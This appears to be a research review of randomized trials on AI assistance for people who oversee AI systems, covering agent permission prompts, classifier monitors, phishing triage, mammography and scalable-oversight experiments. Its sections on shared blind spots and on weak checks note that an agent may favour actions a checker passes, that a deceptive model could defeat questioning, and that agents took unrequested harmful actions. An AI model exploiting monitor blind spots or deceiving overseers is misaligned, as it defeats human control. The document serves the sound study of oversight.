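# Randomized field trials of AI assistance for humans doing oversight work

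## Oversight work, AI assistance and what a randomized trial can show

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. On their account, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The overseer is the person whose job is to judge whether an output or action is acceptable, and to stop or correct it if it is not. Overseers increasingly have AI tools to help them. AI assistance means any machine output that the overseer sees and can use to make that judgment, such as a warning flag, a verdict, a written critique or a piece of evidence.

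Whether such assistance helps overseers catch more problems is an empirical question. A standard way to answer such questions in medicine and economics is a randomized controlled trial, which randomly assigns some people to receive the help and others to work without it.

### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, carries out programming tasks by running commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it first asks the user for permission. Users approve 97% of these prompts, but most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is little evidence of how carefully users review them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more informative experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission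 prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a second AI model that reviews each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

This is a company's own study, published to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers had no codebase of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. The gap between the testers and the classifier is still very large. But no tester saw the classifier's warning before deciding, so the study didn't test assisted oversight. The published counts imply that the testers and the classifier both caught 137 commands, the classifier alone caught 800, the testers alone caught 6, and both missed 110.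 If either could block a command, the pair would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier by itself. If the human could overrule the classifier, the separate scores don't show whether the result would be close to that or fall towards the testers' own rate of 13.6%, as it might if people click through warnings as readily as they click through prompts.

### What the law assumes

Regulators already rely on human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to detect anomalies, disregard or reverse outputs, halt the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. These duties do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit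 scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that an amending law postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026.

Article 14 does not require anyone to show that overseers catch failures. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall between a checklist and an empirical test. The checklist includes items such as whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about over-reliance. In the empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record which bad outputs they detect. The checklist is far cheaper, and Anthropic's testers could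 plausibly pass every item on it.

While the Act was still a draft, the economist Johannes Walter proposed in *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023) that it should require every high-risk application to be tested for whether people can judge the quality of algorithmic advice and overrule it when necessary. He argued that the law should not rely on human oversight where the test showed that it did not prevent harm. An article in The Parliament Magazine from the same period makes the same case and specifies randomized controlled trials, conducted as part of the conformity assessments that high-risk systems must undergo anyway.

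### One hundred items

Suppose an agent issues 100 commands and an overseer reviews each one with the help of a flagging tool. A panel of experts then independently determines which commands were dangerous. Their findings are the ground truth for scoring the overseer. If 10 of the commands were dangerous, the base rate, the share of all items that are real failures, is 10%.

| | Real failures | Acceptable commands |
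|---|---|---|
| Tool flags, overseer stops | 5 | 4 |
| Tool flags, overseer allows | 3 | 5 |
| No flag, overseer stops | 1 | 1 |
| No flag, overseer allows | 1 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 |

The detection rate is the share of real failures that the overseer catches, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the overseer wrongly stops, here 5 of 90 commands, or about 6%. The tool alone flagged 8 of the 10 failures and 9 of the 90 acceptable commands, so its rates were 80% and 10%. Overall accuracy obscures most of these differences. The overseer was right on 91 commands and the tool on 89, even though the tool flagged two more failures. A person who approved every command would have been right on 90 without catching any failures.

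Real base rates are often much lower than 10%. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in Germany found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women screened. If failures were that rare among the agent's commands, and the tool kept its rates of 80% and 10%, only about one flag in 21 would point to a real failure, and an overseer would have some reason to approve most flagged commands.

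Under-reliance means ignoring the tool when it is right. The clearest instances in the table are the three failures that the overseer allowed despite a flag. Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following the tool when it is wrong and doing worse than without it. Possible instances are the four acceptable commands that the overseer stopped after a false flag and the one failure that both the tool and the overseer missed. The overseer might have made the same mistakes unaided. Nobody can check this, because the same overseer's decision on the same command at the same moment cannot be observed both with and without the tool.

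### Why chance has to assign the help

Without randomization, comparing people who use a tool with people who do not can mislead, because the two groups may handle different cases. In a study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to open a viewer with AI support. The software rated every scan, whether or not anyone looked at the rating, so the researchers could check which scans the radiologists had used AI on. It rated 59.4% of scans in the AI group as normal, against 53.3% in the control group, so the radiologists had used AI more on the easy ones. But the AI group also contained more women with dense breasts, in whom cancers are harder to see. Before adjustment, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After the researchers reweighted the groups to balance the mix of radiologists and AI ratings, the figures became 6.7 and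 5.7.

The statistical correction therefore more than doubled the apparent benefit. The correction may well be right. A check with a sham intervention, which should have no effect, gave an estimated effect of 0.8%, though with an uncertainty range from −9.9% to +11.6%. But reweighting can only balance factors that were recorded, and these don't include a radiologist's hunch about a scan.

Selection can also make a useful tool look bad, because overseers who call up an assistant only when something looks odd give it the hardest cases. Teams that adopt a checking tool early may already be more careful than others, or may have just had an accident. Anthropic reports that, among coding sessions its safety systems had already flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the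 classifier. These sessions date from May and June 2026, before the classifier became the default, so users or their employers had chosen the mode. The difference may come from the classifier or from the kind of person who switches it on.

Random assignment removes the problem at its source. Write D(1) for the decision an overseer would make on an item with assistance and D(0) for the decision without it, where 1 means "stop", and let F = 1 mark a real failure. A trial might then set out to estimate

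Δ = P(D(1) = 1 | F = 1) − P(D(0) = 1 | F = 1),

the difference in detection rate between assisted and unassisted overseers. The exact quantity that a trial sets out to estimate is its estimand. Each item reveals only one of the two decisions. But if a coin toss decides which, the assisted and unassisted items are alike on average in everything else, including the hunches, and the difference between the groups estimates Δ. A second estimand with F = 0 gives the effect on false alarms, and a trial needs both, since a tool that made people stop everything would score perfectly on the first.

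### Human alone, AI alone, human with AI

Comparing assisted with unassisted work is only one of the useful comparisons. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the performance of the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with AI. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool wants to compare the human with and without it. An employer deciding whether to keep the human wants to compare the human with AI to the AI alone. In the coding case, "the AI alone" means the classifier blocking commands by itself, not the agent running unchecked. Walter's simplest version of a test compares outcomes under human oversight with those that would have followed without human intervention. That would show whether oversight is better than none, but not whether an assistant improves it.

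In the literature, complementarity means that a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. It is a demanding standard. *Human oversight of AI*, in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical diagnostic program that is right in 90% of cases, supervised by doctors who are right in 80%, and raises the question of how often the doctors could tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Out of 100 cases, the doctors have ten errors to correct and ninety correct answers to leave alone. If they fix six of the errors but overturn seven of the correct answers, the pair gets 89 cases right, one fewer than the program would alone.

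Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the comparison to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received an algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of cases. When judges saw the recommendation, they agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but they made no fewer errors. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judges, whether or not they saw its recommendation.

The ground truth in that trial was also incomplete. When a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how the arrestee would have behaved after release without it, just as nobody sees the damage from a command that an overseer stopped. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Misses can be observed because the item went ahead, but false alarms cannot. Randomization partly solves this problem. The number of false alarms equals the number of acceptable items minus the number of acceptable items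 that the overseer allowed. The total number of acceptable items is unknown, but random assignment makes their share the same, on average, in both groups, so it cancels when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference in error rates without knowing either rate.

Calculating a detection rate requires more information, because its denominator includes the failures among the stopped items. One remedy is the seeded error, a failure that researchers deliberately place in the work, such as the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment.

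### Cases, people or teams

A trial can randomly assign assistance to single cases, people, teams or whole sites, and this choice is its unit of randomization. The Dane County trial assigned hearings, so the same judge decided some with the recommendation and some without. MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews, assigned 105,915 individual women to AI-supported or standard reading. Assigning cases yields many units and cancels out differences in skill between overseers.

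The weakness is that assistance can affect how overseers handle later items without it. Someone who uses an assistant's critiques in the morning may look for the same faults in the afternoon's unassisted items, or may have stopped looking carefully. Either way, their unassisted work no longer shows how they would perform if they had never had help. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about studies of how access to language models changes human performance. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, they list such spillover among the threats to a valid comparison. Overseers in the control group can also paste the command into a chatbot, and the paper notes that AI tools are now so common at work that an AI-free control group is hard to maintain.

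Assigning whole people or teams to one condition keeps learning from spreading between conditions, but makes the estimate less precise. If each overseer judges m items, and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same overseer, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 items each and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so 6,000 judgments provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants.

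### From the laboratory to live work

A laboratory experiment gives volunteers or paid participants an artificial task with known answers. It is cheap and can isolate a single feature of a tool. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check the record of an AI agent's steps. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident with a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. But the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, which a company measuring only speed and satisfaction would have missed.

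The next level up is the prepared-case trial, in which professionals do their usual task on cases that the researchers have assembled. The researchers know the ground truth for every case and can include enough failures to score how well participants handle them. But participants know that no patient or customer will suffer from a mistake, and they see failures far more often than they would at work.

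A field trial takes place during real work, so it is the only kind of study in which the cases, tool, workload and consequences are all real. Even then, the tool can need adjusting for live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system caught 54.1% of cancers on past scans, against 43.7% for the first human reader. When the researchers then ran it at 12 live sites, without letting it affect care, the incoming data differed enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging. Because field trials use real cases, they have less complete ground truth and few failures to count, so a good prepared-case trial may teach more than a small field trial.

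The literature review in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on AI oversight as split between conceptual work and controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

### When evidence from scans and emails carries over

Direct evidence comes from people who judge the outputs or actions of an AI system. So little of it comes from live work that much of the case for or against assistance rests on indirect evidence, from people who use AI to look for cancer on scans, phishing in email or faults in code. The two kinds of evidence are sometimes hard to tell apart. In the scheme of Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist who reads a scan with AI support is doing the underlying task, and the senior colleague who audits the results is the overseer. The same radiologist becomes an overseer when correcting a report that an AI wrote.

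Some of the psychology should transfer, since both kinds of work involve rare failures and a tool that is usually right. But the tasks must also match in whether the person can recognize a failure once it is flagged. A radiologist is trained to reexamine a marked region, while a user who sees a flag on an obscure command may not know what the command does. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that overseeing agents is more demanding than overseeing many earlier automated systems, because people must assess the agent's assumptions and intermediate steps as well as its final output, and these can change while it works. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because it breeds complacency. Results from a setting with frequent failures may therefore overestimate how well people would oversee a reliable agent.

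Ground truth has to be comparable too. A biopsy can settle whether a woman has cancer, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users' standards for a correct agent result were subjective and changed as they worked. A detection rate means little when people disagree about what counts as a failure.

The condition most likely to fail is the one about where the tool's errors fall. An AI assistant may be built on the same model as the agent it checks, and may then miss precisely the mistakes that the agent makes. An attacker or a deceptive model can also favour actions that the checker tends to pass. Tumours share no training data with detection software and do not adapt to it, so phishing, where attackers do adapt, is a closer parallel here than mammography. A trial with radiologists can still measure how often people dismiss a correct flag or accept a false one at a given level of tool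 accuracy, but estimating the detection rate of someone overseeing an agent requires trials with agents.

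## Why a tool's benchmark accuracy does not predict what the assisted overseer catches

Developers usually test a checking tool by running it alone on a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known answers. The test yields the tool's own detection rate, r. But an overseer can dismiss a correct flag, and can catch a failure that the tool missed, so two more quantities determine what the assisted overseer catches:

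assisted detection = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here a is the overseer's catch rate on failures that the tool flags, and b is the catch rate on failures that it does not flag. A benchmark measures r but not a or b. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, derived the same equation, expressed in terms of misses, for people reading mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas.

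### Break-even in a phishing trial

For phishing, both missing numbers exist. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned professional security analysts to sort reported emails with or without verdicts from an AI agent made by Microsoft, Bono's employer. Analysts who saw the verdicts caught 88% of the malicious emails that the agent flagged, but only 54% of those that it labelled harmless. Analysts without the agent caught 82% and 83% of the same two groups. Assistance therefore gained 6 points on the flagged emails and lost 29 on the others, and it raises detection overall only if

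6r > 29(1 − r), that is, r > 29/35 ≈ 83%.

| Agent's own detection rate (r) | Analysts with the agent | Analysts without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| 80% | 81.2% | 82.2% |
| 83% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| 95% | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| 100% | 88.0% | 82.0% |

The trial's email queues simulated an agent with r = 80%, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's measurements on large samples. At that rate, analysts who work through the whole queue would catch about one percentage point less with the agent than without it. If they looked only at flagged emails, b would be zero and they would catch 70%.

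The 83% threshold is a rough figure. The 6-point gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.367), while the 29-point loss probably is not (p = 0.001). The threshold would rise to 100% if the true gain were zero and fall to 66% if it were 15 points. The estimate of b also comes from a single planted miss per analyst.

The analysts had some reason to trust the agent, even though the drop from 83% to 54% looks like carelessness. Bono had told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct. Trusting those verdicts helped on harmless emails that the agent cleared, where analysts with the agent classified 86% correctly, against 65% in the control group. But the same shift in judgment that reduced false alarms made the agent's misses harder to catch. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe operators who fail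 to react to a danger because the computer raised no alarm, and argue that the term "over-reliance" can reflect a misunderstanding of such cases.

### Why a and b may not stay fixed

The table assumes that a and b stay the same as the agent improves. Even then, improving the agent cannot raise detection above a. With a at 88%, analysts using a perfect agent would still miss 12% of malicious emails.

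The assumption is doubtful because overseers may relax as a tool becomes more reliable, which lowers b, or learn where it fails, which raises b. Strigini and colleagues allow for both, but note that in cancer screening the software's misses are so rare that readers may never notice a change in their frequency. A tool can also become more persuasive as it becomes more capable. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) recounts an experiment in which AI advisers argued for the correct answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. With stronger advisers, judges agreed more often and were less accurate.

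Even if overseers behave exactly as before, b can change, because a better tool misses different failures. Strigini and colleagues work through an example with made-up but realistic numbers, in which nine cancers in ten are easy and the rest are difficult. Readers catch 86% of the easy cancers when the software marks them and 82% when it does not, so the marks hardly matter. For difficult cancers, the rates are 60% and 10%. The designers can cut the software's misses tenfold on either the easy or the difficult cancers. The rates below follow from those figures.

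| Software | Its own detection rate (r) | Readers' catch rate when it is silent (b) | Assisted detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.6% | 54% | 81.1% |
| Improved on easy cancers | 95.3% | 20% | 81.3% |
| Improved on difficult cancers | 93.3% | 78% | 82.9% |

The second version would score higher than the third on a benchmark, but readers catch more cancers with the third. With the second version, b falls from 54% to 20% because nearly all the cancers the software still misses are difficult ones, which readers seldom find unaided. With the new r of 95.3% and the values of a and b measured with the original software, the formula would have predicted 82.8%, a gain about eight times as large as the actual one.

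What an assisted overseer catches also depends on how long they have used the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes with continued use. Most published results therefore average over whatever stage of familiarity the participants had reached.

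### Flags when failures are rare

Suppose a tool flags 90% of failures and 5% of acceptable items, and one item in 1,000 is a failure. Out of 100,000 items, it would flag 90 of the 100 failures and 4,995 of the 99,900 acceptable items, so only 90 of its 5,085 flags, or about 1.8%, would be correct. On a benchmark where half the items are failures, about 95% of its flags would be correct. At the 11.88% base rate that Bono found among reported emails in live operations, about 71% would be correct.

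Raising the detection rate barely helps. Even if the tool caught all 100 failures, only 2.0% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%, which is too low for a benchmark with 1,000 acceptable items to measure reliably.

Failures are rare among both flagged and unflagged items, which gives overseers little reason to examine either closely. An overseer who investigates 50 flags a day will find slightly less than one real failure a day, and can easily get into the habit of dismissing flags quickly. That may even be sensible, because stopping an item on the strength of the flag alone is worthwhile only if a missed failure is more than about 55 times as harmful as a wrongful stop. This kind of under-reliance, which Wang and Baiocchi call alert fatigue in medicine, lowers a. Only 10 of the 94,915 unflagged items are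 failures, about one in 9,500, so an overseer who studies them will almost never find one. That discourages the checking that keeps b up.

The flags still help, because they concentrate 90% of the failures in 5% of the items. But someone has to separate the 90 real failures from the 4,995 false alarms. At five minutes a flag, that takes about 424 hours. Spending only 30 seconds a flag reduces the total to 42 hours but probably also lowers *a*.

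Prepared-case trials usually contain far more failures than this, and Strigini and colleagues warn that the higher share may affect how readers perform. In Bono's trial, a fifth of the emails in the queue were malicious. Values of a and b measured at that rate may be too optimistic for work where one item in 1,000 is a failure.

### Shared blind spots

A tool adds to what an overseer catches only where the overseer would otherwise have missed the failure. For the same reason, keeping a person alongside a good tool is worth most where the tool errs and the person does not. Standalone detection rates don't reveal how many items of either kind exist. If an overseer and a tool each catch 80% of failures, the most that the pair could catch between them ranges from 80%, if both miss the same fifth, to 100%, if they never miss the same one. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 96%.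 In general, the chance that both miss a failure is

(tool's miss rate × overseer's miss rate) + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the failures that are hard for the tool tend to be hard for the person as well.

Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment gives limited evidence of this overlap when people oversee an agent. The testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. The second figure is based on only six refusals, but it suggests that the testers were least useful where the classifier failed.

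In the experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), participants judged items in several domains with advice from an AI. Correct advice improved their performance least on a set of book reviews. The paper suggests that human and AI errors overlapped more there, so participants saw fewer cases in which the AI was right and they were wrong, and may have learned to rely on it less.

People may also have less to add as models improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people who consulted a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants did worse when they talked to the model for longer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that some of the success came from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy works only as long as people know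 things that the model does not.

If the tool reports its confidence and whichever of the tool and the overseer is more confident decides each item, the resulting decisions can be less accurate than either would make alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved a general version of this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that both parties are calibrated, which means that among the items to which a party assigns a 20% chance of failure, 20% really are failures. Any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into one yes-or-no decision will, in some situations, be less accurate than the worse of the two parties, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

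An artificial set of 100 items illustrates how this can happen:

| AI's estimate of failure | Overseer's estimate of failure | Items | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60 | 0 |
| 20% | 60% | 15 | 15 |
| 60% | 20% | 15 | 15 |
| 60% | 60% | 10 | 0 |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. Each gives 75 items a 20% chance of being failures and 25 items a 60% chance, and each group contains 15 failures. Working alone and stopping the items it rates at 60%, each party catches 15 of the 30 failures and is right on 75 of the 100 items. Each catches the 15 failures the other misses, and the only items both would stop are 10 that are not failures. If the more confident party decides, the one that sees no problem wins every disagreement, because 20% is further from even odds than 60%. The pair then catches none of the failures and is right on only 60 items. Someone who knew how the two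 parties' errors overlapped would stop the items on which the estimates disagree and catch all 30 failures.

Real errors are rarely this perverse, and the theorem is about guarantees rather than average performance. It also allows a calibrated party to safely overrule the other when completely certain. A more practical option is to use past data on how the human's and the AI's errors coincide to support a better rule. Using confidence can also work well without any guarantee. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by AI. Routing each sentence to the AI or a human according to the AI's confidence outperformed both AI and human ratings alone, but showing raters the AI's verdicts and confidence scores led them to rely on it too much.

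### Language models alone and in people's hands

The formula treats r as a property of the tool. When the tool is a chatbot, r also depends on what the person tells it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Participants read medical scenarios, named the conditions that might be responsible and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

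When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

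In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so about 26 points of the original 95 were lost before the user received the advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Roughly another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

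Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the trial. When other language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores across the scenarios were unrelated to those of real participants. This is a reason to doubt that simulated overseers could replace real ones in a trial.

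The evidence is indirect and comes from old models, since the researchers collected the data in autumn 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They expect newer models to do better on benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better. The participants were also laypeople describing an imaginary illness, while a professional overseer might give the tool the complete record of an agent's actions, which would remove much of the first loss. The second loss, failing to recognize the correct suggestion among several, is closer to an overseer's problem.

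The gap also appears on non-medical exam questions. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had paid online participants answer 396 questions from a standard benchmark, in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. When the models were scored alone in the usual way, replying only with the letter of an answer, their accuracy differed from that of people using them by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the models answer freely cut the difference to 10 points. With free answers, the stronger model led the weaker one by 25 points when each worked alone, but people using the stronger model led people using the weaker one by only 5 to 9 points, depending on whether they first attempted the question themselves.

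Two effects narrowed the gap between the models. Users phrased questions less completely than the benchmark did, which hurt the stronger model's accuracy more, and they sometimes noticed mistakes in the reasoning, which the weaker model made more often. A buyer who compared the two models on the benchmark would have greatly overestimated the benefit of the better one. The benchmark also did not reliably predict which questions people would get right. The correlation between the model's accuracy and the users' accuracy across questions was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues would have expected around 0.9 if people had simply passed on the model's answers. Adding people's unaided accuracy on each question raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

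### What pooled experiments add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because chance helps decide which of two noisy scores is higher, but most of the pattern came from a real difference between situations. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

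In one experiment, the same kinds of participants used the same interface for different tasks, and the AI was equally accurate on two of those tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI scored 73% on both tasks, but people assisted by it scored 69% on one and 90% on the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they analysed, so this ability mattered in almost all of them. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

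Most of those experiments predate capable chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later review by the same researchers, covers experiments with generative AI and updates itself, using AI agents to find papers and extract results. It reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

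These averages mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, and none of them is a detection rate. They also vary too much to forecast the effect of a particular tool. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculated the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall. For the quality of diagnosis and treatment decisions, that range included the possibility of no benefit, according to the paper's conclusion as quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026).

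The pessimistic results may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In the typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 items in one session, without practice, and never learned whether they had been right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

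No experiment in the set varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. If Berger and colleagues are right, people can learn when to trust a tool, provided they find out when it was wrong. A radiologist may eventually get that feedback from a biopsy, but an overseer who approves an agent's command usually hears nothing more about it, whether the command was harmless or did unnoticed damage. The experiments without feedback may therefore be the better guide to oversight work.

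## Laboratory experiments on people checking language models' answers

An experiment on overseeing a model that knows more than its overseers needs questions that the overseers cannot answer themselves but other people can. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed such a design, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge how well they did. The non-experts stand in for future overseers of systems that outperform everyone, and the experts provide the ground truth that those overseers would lack.

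### Sandwiching and the strategy of deferring

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version run at Anthropic. "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. The researchers used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of calling on experts. Some questions came from practice exams in specialist subjects, and others were about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to read. Participants could question a chat model in any way they liked.

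| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people working with the model scored about ten points higher than either people or the model alone, whichever was better, which is a clear case of complementarity. The evidence is thin, though. The results for each task come from four people. A fifth person on each task scored far higher than the others without help (84% on the exams, 89% on the stories), and Bowman and colleagues excluded both because they no longer fitted the role of non-expert. Participants were not randomly assigned; everyone worked with the model first and then answered a different set of questions without it. The screen also showed the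 correct answer after every question, which overseers at work rarely see. Despite this feedback, participants ended up overconfident. When the group's combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

Participants credited their success to cross-examining the model. They asked for single facts, cleared the chat and asked again, or put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed this study and found that longer conversations were linked to worse answers, which casts doubt on that explanation for the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed a wider gap, 3.6 messages against 5.8. Hard questions probably lead to long conversations, so this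 does not prove that talking to the model did harm. But it is consistent with Recchia and colleagues' suspicion that participants used a simpler strategy of answering what they knew and deferring on the rest.

A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could have raised participants' scores. Suppose they either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. An unaided score of 57.2% then means that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they had accepted the model's answer on all the other questions, and it was right on 57.2% of those, they would have scored about 76%, almost exactly their actual score. The match is partly luck, since the model was probably weaker on the questions that people found hard. Still, people could get a result like this without any skill at judging the model's answers.

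The strategy works less well as models improve. If a person knows a share k of the answers, and the model is right on a share m of those same questions, then

gain over the model alone = k × (1 − m).

If the overseer knows the answer to 43% of questions (k) and the model is right on 57% (m), the two together score 18 points higher than the model alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the gain falls to 2 points. About 3 answers in 100 would still be wrong, all on questions where the overseer doesn't know the answer and defers to the model.

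The story questions fit this account less well. On these questions, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the length of a conversation and the accuracy of the answer, and people who had not read the story had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Participants told Bowman and colleagues that they would ask the model for a quotation and then look for it in the text. They could check the model this way because they had the text in front of them.

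### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

For their own two experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two options, and the model's answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant who always copied them would get the same score.

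In the first experiment, 192 online workers each answered four questions before and after talking to GPT-3.5. The model's direct answer was wrong on exactly one of the four. A randomly chosen half also read a model-written argument for each option before the conversation. Accuracy across both groups rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% that participants would have scored by copying the model's direct answers.

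According to the published counts, participants gave the correct answer in 72 (37.5%) of the 192 cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong, which is worse than a coin toss. The counts imply that participants were correct in about 82% of the cases in which the model was right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model itself switched to the correct answer during the chat, and in another 12 the participant seems to have mistyped, already known the answer, broken the rules or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, participants exposed the error by questioning the model, either drawing out contradictions or piecing the answer together from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues add that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently, or one that is wrong but consistent.

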